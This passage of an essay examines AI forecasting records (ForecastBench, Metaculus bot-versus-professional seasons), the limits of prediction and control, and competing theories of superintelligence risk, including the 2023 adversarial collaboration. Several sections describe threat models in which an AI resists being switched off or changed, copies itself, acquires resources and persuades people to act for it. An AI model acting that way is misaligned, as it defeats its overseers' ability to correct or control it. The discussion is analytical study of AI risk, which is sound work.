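Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, explains the index on which ForecastBench reports its results. Someone who always says 50% scores 50, and someone who is always certain and always right scores 100. If B is the average Brier score on the halved scale, both examples fit the formula

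index = 100 × (1 − √B).

Superforecasters scored 68.9 and the best AI system 68.8. Ordinary people averaged 62.8, and language models with no special tuning scored just over 61. Harford points out that all these scores are closer to what guessing would earn than to a perfect score.

### The Metaculus tournaments

Metaculus compares people and bots on the same questions at the same time, so the human baseline is current. In spring 2026, ten professional forecasters with excellent records answered 99 questions that bots also answered. The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it. The bots had the last 90 minutes and could not see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus combined the professionals' forecasts into one team forecast, and did the same for the ten bots that had done best on a separate set of questions.

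On a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score is

100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened / professionals' probability for it).

Zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's average for each season in which the teams were compared, and Metaculus's earlier reports give the confidence intervals.

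| Season | Bot team's score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | includes zero (p = 0.935) |

If the professionals gave a 60% chance to what happened, a score of −20 means the bots gave it about 49%, and a score of −0.26 means they gave it about 59.8%. The professionals clearly beat the bots in three of the first four seasons, and the bots did not improve steadily until 2026.

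The professionals still have an advantage as individuals. Four of the ten beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. Metaculus warns that luck affects these individual rankings more than it affects the team comparison.

Bots also compete with the public in the Metaculus Cup. An article quoted in Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *computers are beating humans at predicting future outcomes* (2025) reports that a bot from the company Mantic came eighth out of 549 in the summer of 2025, the first time a bot had reached the top ten. Preseen's system came third in the spring 2026 Cup, behind two people. On August 20, 2026, with the summer Cup still running, a bot called laertes led with 661 points, ahead of two people with 621 and 588, and bots held five of the top ten places.

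The Cup is weaker evidence than the matches against professionals. Wilson, who runs such comparisons at Metaculus, cautioned that the 2025 contest had only 60 questions and that most entrants were amateurs. De Neufville likens Cup results to exhibition matches, though his own company's system did well.

### What the tests leave out

Most questions in these contests are about the next few months. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), Alexander lists some harder kinds, including conditional forecasts, which researchers can score only when the condition comes true. Cochrane had said that conditional forecasting was the hedgehog's strength. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems in about 2025, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute told Alexander that AI systems were probably still behind top superforecasters on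 conditional questions, and that a better test was coming.

Knowing what a policy would cause is even harder. As the stimulus example showed, a conditional forecast can be right because of a correlation alone. An AI system could try to separate cause from correlation by forecasting every combination of the relevant conditions. Ten yes-or-no conditions give 1,024 (2¹⁰) combinations, which is far too many for a human team but would only add to the cost of using an AI system.

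To check such forecasts, the institute is using *Freeciv*, a free strategy game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision, and play on from there many times. This is close to the simulated histories that a contributor to the 2010 symposium proposed and Tetlock thought impractical. The method gives true answers about cause and effect, but only under the game's rules, so a system that does well may have learned the game rather than how countries behave.

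Contests with short deadlines cannot test forecasts for 2040, and they are a poor test of forecasts about rare upheavals. Suppose a contest had 99 questions about independent disasters, each with a 1% chance of happening. There is a 37% chance that none would happen (0.99⁹⁹ ≈ 0.37), and in that case a forecaster who said 0% to everything would beat one who correctly said 1%. Forecasts of AI progress are also weak. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem in mathematics that year, and by November it had done so.

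The tests also treat forecasters as spectators. Nobody on ForecastBench is trying to make the events happen.

### Where the limit lies

The Economist asked whether forecasting has limits that neither people nor AI can pass, in an article that Jutarnji list published in Croatian as *Stižu superprognostičari* (2026). Gardner and Tetlock argued in 2011 that history has an irreducible indeterminacy, and that nobody knows where the limit lies. There was little chance of finding it while people were the only good judgemental forecasters, because a human team that stopped improving might have reached the limit of what anyone could know, or just the limit of what people can read and work out.

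Some events may be partly unpredictable for any forecaster. Suppose a government has a 30% chance of falling this year, given everything anyone could find out today. The best possible forecast is then 30%, with an expected Brier score of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 on the halved scale.

The superforecasters' ForecastBench score of 68.9, which corresponds to a Brier score of about 0.097, can't show how much room is left for improvement. If every event on the test really had a chance of about 11% or 89%, a forecaster who knew those chances exactly would get about the same score, and no one could expect to do better. If someone could have worked out the answers in advance from available facts, a score near 100 would be possible. The superforecasters' score is consistent with both cases.

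The trend in later scores would be more informative. If AI systems improved for years and then levelled off near the best humans, despite having more computing power and processing far more text, that would suggest the best humans were already close to the limit on such questions. The evidence would be stronger if systems with different designs and sources levelled off at the same score.

A plateau could also have more ordinary causes. An AI system that mostly copies market prices will do about as well as the people who set them. De Neufville notes that the top human forecasters already use AI to find information and add to their own analysis. If humans and AI systems rely on the same tools, the gap between them could stay near zero while both keep improving.

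If AI systems instead pulled well ahead of human forecasters, that would show that human accuracy was not the limit. Prediction markets may offer an early sign of this. The founder of one AI forecasting company told Alexander that its system had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Profits like that suggest that market prices did not reflect all the available information. But a system could earn them by reading announcements faster than other traders, which would not show that it can forecast further ahead. Even a large improvement in accuracy on three-month questions might not make ten-year questions any more predictable.

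Matching human forecasters does not show whether AI systems will stop near the human level or pass it, because they would reach that level in either case. The change from −1.25 in spring to −0.26 in summer is too small to distinguish the two possibilities (p = 0.784). The margin of error in spring was 3.6 points, with about 100 shared questions. Metaculus would need about 1,300 questions, or 13 such seasons, to reduce it to 1 point.

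The spring results give one reason to think there is room for improvement. Two forecasters who had the same information and knew the true chances would always give the same number. The professionals beat the bots on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins, so the two teams' forecasts often differed. At least one team was therefore missing something the other knew or understood. Combining their forecasts and checking whether the result beats both would be an easy way to find out how much.

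### Prediction and control

Even a firm limit on prediction would not limit control to the same degree. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees by measuring the temperature and turning the heating on or off, without forecasting the weather.

If a quantity moves up or down by 1 at random each day, after 100 days it will typically be about 10 away from where it started, since the typical distance grows with the square root of the time. No forecaster can predict the direction. But someone who sees the quantity every day and can push it back by the same amount can keep it within 1 of its starting point indefinitely, even with no more foresight than the forecaster.

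This kind of control depends on speed. If his reports arrive 25 days late, he can cancel only the older movements, and the quantity will typically be about 5 from the target. Tolstoy's Napoleon had this problem at Borodino, where the situation had changed by the time his orders arrived. Faster messengers would have helped him, and better predictions might have too.

AI systems can shorten such delays. De Neufville says a language model can do research and analysis in half an hour that would take him a week. An official at the research organisation RAND said human forecasters would need months just to make first forecasts on all the questions it follows, let alone update them regularly. An actor that can revise its plans every hour may need to forecast only a few hours ahead.

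Prediction can also be easier when the forecaster controls the outcome. Harford cites the philosopher Carissa Véliz, who points out that a forecaster can be certain where a person will be tomorrow only by forcing that person to be there. A company that forecasts a factory opening in June, and then opens it in June, gets an excellent Brier score without any special insight. A forecasting record is evidence of foresight only when the forecaster could not influence the outcome.

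Reacting quickly is not enough. The person in the example could also push as hard as the random movements did, and nobody was pushing against him. An equally strong rival with a different target could stop him from reaching his, however quickly he reacted. Some events also cannot be reversed. A government can undo a bad interest-rate decision at the next meeting but cannot take back a nuclear strike, so it still needs foresight or a wide margin of safety for such events.

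## What the record implies for grand theories of superintelligence

Strong rivals and irreversible mistakes limit how far any actor can control events. The main theories of superintelligence disagree about whether those limits would constrain a system far more capable than any person or government. Each theory relies heavily on one idea, so a reader may wonder whether Tetlock's findings about hedgehogs are a reason to distrust it.

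### Intelligence as decisive power

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the pessimistic theory its standard form in *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that an AI system able to improve its own design might get so far ahead of everyone else that it could dominate the world, a lead he called a "decisive strategic advantage". He also argued that high intelligence is compatible with almost any goal, so a superintelligence need not care about people. Whatever its goal, it would have reasons to gather resources and to stop anyone from switching it off. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes his conclusion that an unfriendly superintelligence "would prevent us from replacing it or changing its preferences".

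Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reached a bleaker conclusion in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Developers train AI systems by adjusting billions of numbers until the behaviour looks right, and Yudkowsky and Soares think this gives them little control over a system's eventual goals. In their view, a superintelligence with strange goals would use the Earth's matter and energy to pursue them, and people would die as a side effect. They do not claim to know how it would win. Someone playing chess against the best program can likewise safely predict losing without being able to predict the program's moves.

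The chess comparison works only if intelligence decides the contest. Chess players start with equal pieces, and nothing off the board affects the game. An AI system would start without land, factories or legal rights, against billions of people who have them. A large enough handicap lets a weak player beat a strong one, so the pessimists' case holds only if intelligence can outweigh any handicap people could impose. They have serious arguments for this, since such a system might copy itself, earn money online and persuade people to act for it. But these are claims about the world, which chess results cannot settle.

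Bostrom wrote in his preface that many of the points in his book were probably wrong. He relied on surveys of experts to conclude that human-level machine intelligence would probably arrive by mid-century. According to *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), those experts may already have absorbed the predictions of futurists such as Ray Kurzweil, whose arguments Bostrom rejected. That would make the surveys weak evidence about dates, but it has no bearing on whether intelligence brings power. Yudkowsky and Soares are close to certain of their claim, but they limit it to a superintelligence built with anything like present methods.

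### Power held back, or put to good use

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, set out the best-known alternative in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor. They argue that what matters is power, the ability to change one's environment, and that intelligence is only one source of it. Narayanan defended the view in "Intelligence Isn’t Power," an October 2026 episode of *The Ezra Klein Show*.

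Narayanan and Kapoor's one idea is that a new ability changes society only after people have put it to use, which takes decades. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a World Bank talk based on their essay, Narayanan divides the process into four stages: a method such as a language model, a product such as a code editor, early adoption by individuals, and adaptation by everyone else. Each stage has its own speed limit, and the last may require new laws or reorganised institutions. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), he and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still uses technology from the middle of the 20th century although the drawbacks of not replacing it are obvious.

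One often-cited prediction is from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. He has since withdrawn it. The Mayo Clinic now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and Prospect reports that it has 55% more radiologists than in 2016. One hospital is not much evidence, though, and a program that reads scans is very different from a system that could do a radiologist's whole job.

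Pessimists reply that a sufficiently capable system would remove the obstacles itself. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* attributes versions of this argument to Leopold Aschenbrenner and the researcher Tom Davidson. Such a system could learn on the job, adapt to each organisation and solve its own deployment problems, so the slow spread of earlier technologies would be a poor guide to how fast it would spread. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, written by members of the team behind *AI 2027*, rejects six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims, including that adoption will be slow and that people can control advanced AI without first giving it the right goals.

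Neither side is right about every obstacle. A system that needs no training and fits into existing offices would remove much of the delay of learning to use new tools, but it would not shorten a drug trial that must follow patients for five years or make a legislature meet sooner. A system that ignored the law could get around some of these limits, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep control of AI, so the dispute over adoption partly depends on the dispute over control.

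Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agrees with the pessimists about the power of intelligence but hopes that people will mostly use it well. He imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", which *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes as a huge number of AI models working together without supervision on tasks that last weeks. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he predicted that this could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five or ten.

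Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, link to that essay as an example of technological determinism, the view that superintelligence will sweep aside every bottleneck. This is only half fair, because Amodei himself lists bottlenecks, including slow experiments, scarce data and human institutions, and so expects years of rapid change rather than an overnight transformation. He does think that intelligence will eventually get around many of them. He is more guarded about politics, where he sees no strong reason to think that AI will favour democracy or peace unless people work for it.

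In a footnote to the 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor also acknowledge that their whole theory might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which build better ones in turn. In the main text, they said that self-improvement would not lead to superintelligence because a better design does not remove obstacles outside the system. By November 2026, Kapoor and colleagues had listed the prospects of self-improvement among the topics their new research organisation would study.

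### Thinking style and credibility

A sceptic might argue that Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction deserves little weight because they rely on one idea, and Tetlock found that such people forecast poorly. Farrell and Shalizi (2026) already criticise this style of theorising in *AI as Social Technology*, where they object to "sweeping visions" in which artificial general intelligence dissolves human institutions and leaves only progress.

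Tetlock's evidence supports a small part of this argument. His hedgehogs gave too many extreme probabilities, so a person who is nearly certain of an outcome because of one idea is probably overconfident. But he measured thinking style with a questionnaire, and there are no published scores for Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Narayanan or Amodei. Thinking style also predicted very little in the Good Judgment Project. Tetlock's forecasting questions were mostly about ordinary politics and economics over a few years, so the results are weak evidence about what would follow from an event that has never happened.

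Even if the discount is justified, someone has to decide how large it should be and which way it should move the estimate. Three example estimates of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe are 99%, 20% and 0.12%. The last two are the medians of a worried group and a sceptical group in an experiment described below. One simple correction for overconfidence moves each estimate halfway towards a neutral starting point, so the result depends on which starting point is chosen. Halfway is measured in log odds, the logarithm of the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not.

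| Stated chance | Moved halfway towards 50% | Moved halfway towards 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 91% | 50% |
| 20% | 33% | 4.8% |
| 0.12% | 3.4% | 0.35% |

The correction always lowers the 99% estimate and raises the 0.12% estimate, so it counts against confident reassurance as well as confident alarm. It may raise or lower the 20% estimate. A person who says "discount the pessimists" has usually already assumed a low starting point, perhaps because most feared technologies did not end the world. The pessimists would start from what happened to other species when humans arrived. Tetlock's research does not show which comparison is right.

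The discount also applies to theories that deny the power of intelligence. Tolstoy's view that no leader directs events is as sweeping as Bostrom's. Napoleon's failure at Borodino is also weak evidence about an AI system with faster and better information.

Narayanan and Kapoor think that people and institutions can shape the future a great deal, so they are not Tolstoyans. But their theory is a single causal account of how technology changes society, and they describe it as a worldview. They write that if they are wrong, they will more likely be "wrong wholesale than slightly wrong", which is what one would expect of a theory with one central idea.

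Their forecasts are more foxlike than their theory. When the *AI 2027* team asked them what 2027 would look like, they answered that it would be pretty much like 2025. Predicting little change was hard to beat in the 2022 tournament, though it failed badly on AI benchmarks in 2025. They also point out that many people expected AI-driven election manipulation soon, but it has not happened, while the popularity of AI companions surprised most observers. These examples are a reason to take their doubts about social predictions seriously, but a weaker reason to believe that superintelligence would have little power, because no one has yet seen a superintelligence at work.

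### A fox's estimate

A fox would probably decline to choose one theory and would give some weight to each. Suppose she considers three models of what follows if someone builds a superintelligence. In the pessimistic model, the chance of catastrophe is 80%. In a middle model, rivals and institutions usually contain the system, and the chance is 10%. In an optimistic model, people keep control throughout, and the chance is 2%. She gives the models weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, so her overall estimate is

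0.3 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.24 + 0.05 + 0.004 = 0.294, or 29.4%.

These numbers are invented, but the pattern is general. The fox thinks the pessimistic model is probably wrong, but her estimate is still high, and more than four-fifths of it comes from that model. Being eclectic makes her less certain than Yudkowsky and Soares, but it doesn't make the probability of the extreme outcome negligible.

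Different weights give very different answers.

| Pessimistic | Middle | Optimistic | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 51.2% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 29.4% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 13.8% |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.49 | 6.8% |

Each percentage point of weight that she moves from the optimistic model to the pessimistic one adds 0.78 points to her estimate. The optimistic model's exact probability hardly matters, since lowering it from 2% to 0.01% would reduce her estimate only from 29.4% to 29.0%.

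The forecasting record doesn't show what her weights should be, and in Tetlock's scenario exercises, foxes gave too much probability to each story they could imagine. Making the weights add up to 1 does not fully protect her from this error. With equal weights on the three models, her estimate is 30.7%. If she then splits the pessimistic model into three versions (say, a sudden takeover, a slow one and an accident) and gives all five models equal weight, her estimate rises to 50.4%, although she has learned nothing new.

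Narayanan and Kapoor warn that anyone who mixes their theory with *AI 2027* risks "an internally inconsistent hodgepodge". That is a fair objection to a story in which AI follows one theory at some times and the other at other times. It doesn't apply to the fox's average, because she supposes that one of the theories is right and does not know which. Narayanan and Kapoor's own remark about being wrong wholesale is a good argument for treating the theories this way.

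A better objection is that a single number doesn't show how little the fox knows. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a die that has a star on one side and may have stars on three others, so the chance of rolling a star could be anywhere from 1/6 to 4/6. If the fox can say only that the pessimistic model deserves a weight between 0.1 and 0.5, and she divides the rest between the other two models in the same proportion as before, her estimate ranges from 15% to 44%.

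She can sometimes act on the range alone. A precaution worth taking whenever the chance of catastrophe exceeds 10% is worth taking anywhere in the range, but one worth taking only above 30% might not be. The models also differ on the downsides of precautions. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would do real harm if AI turns out to be a normal technology. For such measures, she has to compare the results under each model separately rather than rely on an average chance of catastrophe.

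### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether people who weigh considerations differently would move closer together if they talked for long enough. The experts and superforecasters in its 2022 tournament had failed to persuade each other. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues including Tetlock, describes the result.

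Eleven people who were sceptical of AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, took part in an "adversarial collaboration" with 11 who were concerned about it, mostly AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. In an adversarial collaboration, opponents have to describe each other's views fairly and look together for evidence that would change their minds. The participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing online and in video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31.

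The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse that, for at least a million years, kept the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year. The table gives each group's median answers.

| Question | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
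| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI exceeds humans in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| At least one very bad outcome from AI in the next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs, but the sceptics' arguments don't seem to have been the main reason. Three of the six cited how governments and the public responded to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. One had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived, one moved some probability from catastrophe to a takeover that people survive, and one gave no reason.

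When the researchers asked each side for the other's best arguments, the answers closely matched what the other side had said, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap. Lack of time does not explain it either, though real understanding may take more than eight weeks. Adversarial collaborations also often end without agreement. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in one reported a change of belief, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated.

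The participants then looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and could change their estimates for 2100. The crux expected to narrow the gap most was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance and the median sceptic 1%. The researchers expected the answer to shrink the gap between a typical pair of opponents, which was 22.7 percentage points, by only 1.2 points.

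If the tests found these abilities, the concerned member's estimate would rise from 22.9% to 30.5% and the sceptic's would stay near 0.2%, so the gap between them would widen. The gap would narrow only if the tests found nothing, because the concerned member's estimate would then fall to 19.4%.

Many developments that people argue about in public would hardly have changed either group's views. Faster American economic growth by 2030 would have made no difference to the median participant in either group. The sceptics gave a 20% chance, and the concerned group 10%, that AI would solve novel mathematical problems by 2030. The AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 would presumably count. But the median sceptic had expected such a result to change their view very little, and the median concerned participant had expected it to make them slightly less worried.

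The researchers acknowledge that these conditional forecasts are unreliable. They twice asked the concerned group how likely it would consider existential catastrophe if, by 2030, AI had killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events. The median estimate was 37% after about ten minutes' thought and 17% after about an hour's. Most concerned participants also expected new AI policies to have little effect on their views, but several of them gave growing political attention as the reason their views had changed.

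### Differences of worldview

Much of the remaining disagreement was about how to reason. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted long theoretical arguments. One told an opponent that "whenever theory hits reality, reality usually overwhelms theory", unless the theory has something like mathematics behind it. The concerned group thought AI would change the world too much for base rates to help, and were more willing to follow an argument through several steps.

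Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics thought it was the claim that AI would wipe out a species that had survived for hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned group thought it was the claim that humans would continue to survive alongside something much smarter than themselves.

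They also multiplied probabilities in opposite directions. Sceptics listed everything that has to go wrong for humanity to die out, while concerned participants listed everything that has to go right for it to survive. Suppose each list has five independent items, each with a 50% chance. The chance that all five happen is 0.5⁵, or about 3%, which the sceptic assigns to extinction and the concerned participant assigns to survival. Both calculations are correct, so the answer depends almost entirely on which outcome a person takes as the default. A useful next step would have been to ask each pair to agree on one list that included the ways a failure at one step could be repaired at the next.

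Each side trusted its own kind of expert. The median concerned participant would have become much less worried if at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates of the risk by 2030, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered that question would not have changed their estimates at all. For the sceptics, the most influential question would have been whether superforecasters changed their minds.

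The main report gives no scores for thinking style, so we can't tell from it whether the sceptics are foxes and the concerned group hedgehogs. The sceptics' assumption that the world changes slowly is also one big idea. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests studying whether trust in theoretical arguments correlates with forecasting accuracy, which would be a more direct test than asking people whether they are hedgehogs or foxes.

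The groups' forecasts were closest over the longest period, 1,000 years. They gave similar chances of extinction, a halving of the population or a severe fall in well-being, but the concerned group put most of that risk before 2100, while the sceptics spread it over the centuries. Some sceptics thought that even a 1% risk of extinction was too high. The two sides therefore disagreed much more about how soon AI would become dangerous than about whether it ever would, and the next few years can provide some evidence about the timing.

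### Observations that could be scored

Some proposed tests don't distinguish between the theories. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) proposes a "forecastability test", under which AI counts as normal science for as long as simple scaling models predict its performance. But many pessimists expect superintelligence because they extrapolate those same scaling trends. An observation is useful if it is clearly more likely under one theory than under its rivals.

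| Observation | Deadline | What people have predicted |
|---|---|---|
| AI clearly beats trained human teams at forecasting politics | None given | Narayanan and Kapoor: it will not |
| AI clearly beats trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests | None given | Narayanan and Kapoor: it will not |
| AI achieves recursive self-improvement | End of 2028 | Jack Clark of Anthropic: 60% |
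| Testers find that a model can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off | End of 2030 | Concerned 25%, sceptics 1% |
| Developers try to shut down a costly AI system because it sought power | 2030 | Concerned 30%, sceptics 5% |

The forecasting prediction is the easiest to check, because the contests already exist. Narayanan and Kapoor think that trained human teams with simple tools are already close to the limit of what can be predicted. Scott Alexander replied that evolution never selected humans for good Brier scores, so there is no reason to think they have reached a limit. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that human ability comes from tools and training as well as biology. By the summer of 2026, the best bots had matched professional forecasters, which is compatible with either view. A clear lead for the bots over several seasons would count against Narayanan and Kapoor.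 The organisers would have to decide beforehand which tools the humans may use, because a team that relies on the best AI forecaster is unlikely to fall far behind it.

Clark's forecast, as the newsletter *Welcome to May 5, 2026* (2026) reports it, needs a definition of self-improvement. AI systems already help write their successors' software, and someone could call that self-improvement. A stricter test would hold computing power fixed and measure whether progress speeds up with each generation of AI systems that do the research. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor thought the field was nowhere close to self-improvement, so a clear success by 2028 would surprise them. They would still expect its effects on society to be slow.

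Those effects are harder to score, because the two sides disagree even about the present. Narayanan and Kapoor note that nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of its users used them on a given day. In surveys of American doctors, the share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% to 12% between 2023 and 2024. The other side points to how quickly hundreds of millions of people took up chatbots. Low productivity figures do not settle the disagreement. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* treats them as compatible with both slow adoption and a "J-curve", in which a new technology raises productivity only after firms have reorganised around it. A better measure would be how many decisions hospitals, courts and banks let AI systems make without a person's approval.

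Narayanan would significantly revise his view if a fairly general personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025 or 2026, according to *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum. The deadline is near, but people could argue for years about whether a given product qualifies.

The fox could use any of these results to revise her weights. Suppose an observation has a 60% chance under her pessimistic model, 30% under the middle one and 10% under the optimistic one. If it happens, she uses Bayes' theorem to raise the weight of the pessimistic model from 0.3 to 0.51, and her estimate of catastrophe goes from 29% to 46%. If it does not happen by the deadline, her estimate falls to 21%.

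This works only if supporters of each theory state their probabilities before they know the result, but Narayanan and Kapoor are reluctant to describe the world of 2035 or 2045. They think detailed scenarios make sense only within the other side's worldview, and would rather improve measurements of what AI can do now. They plan to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project for testing AI agents, into an early warning system for when agents become capable enough to transform particular fields. Forecasting and measurement are compatible, since forecasters on both sides could give probabilities for when each warning will come and how long the field will then take to change.
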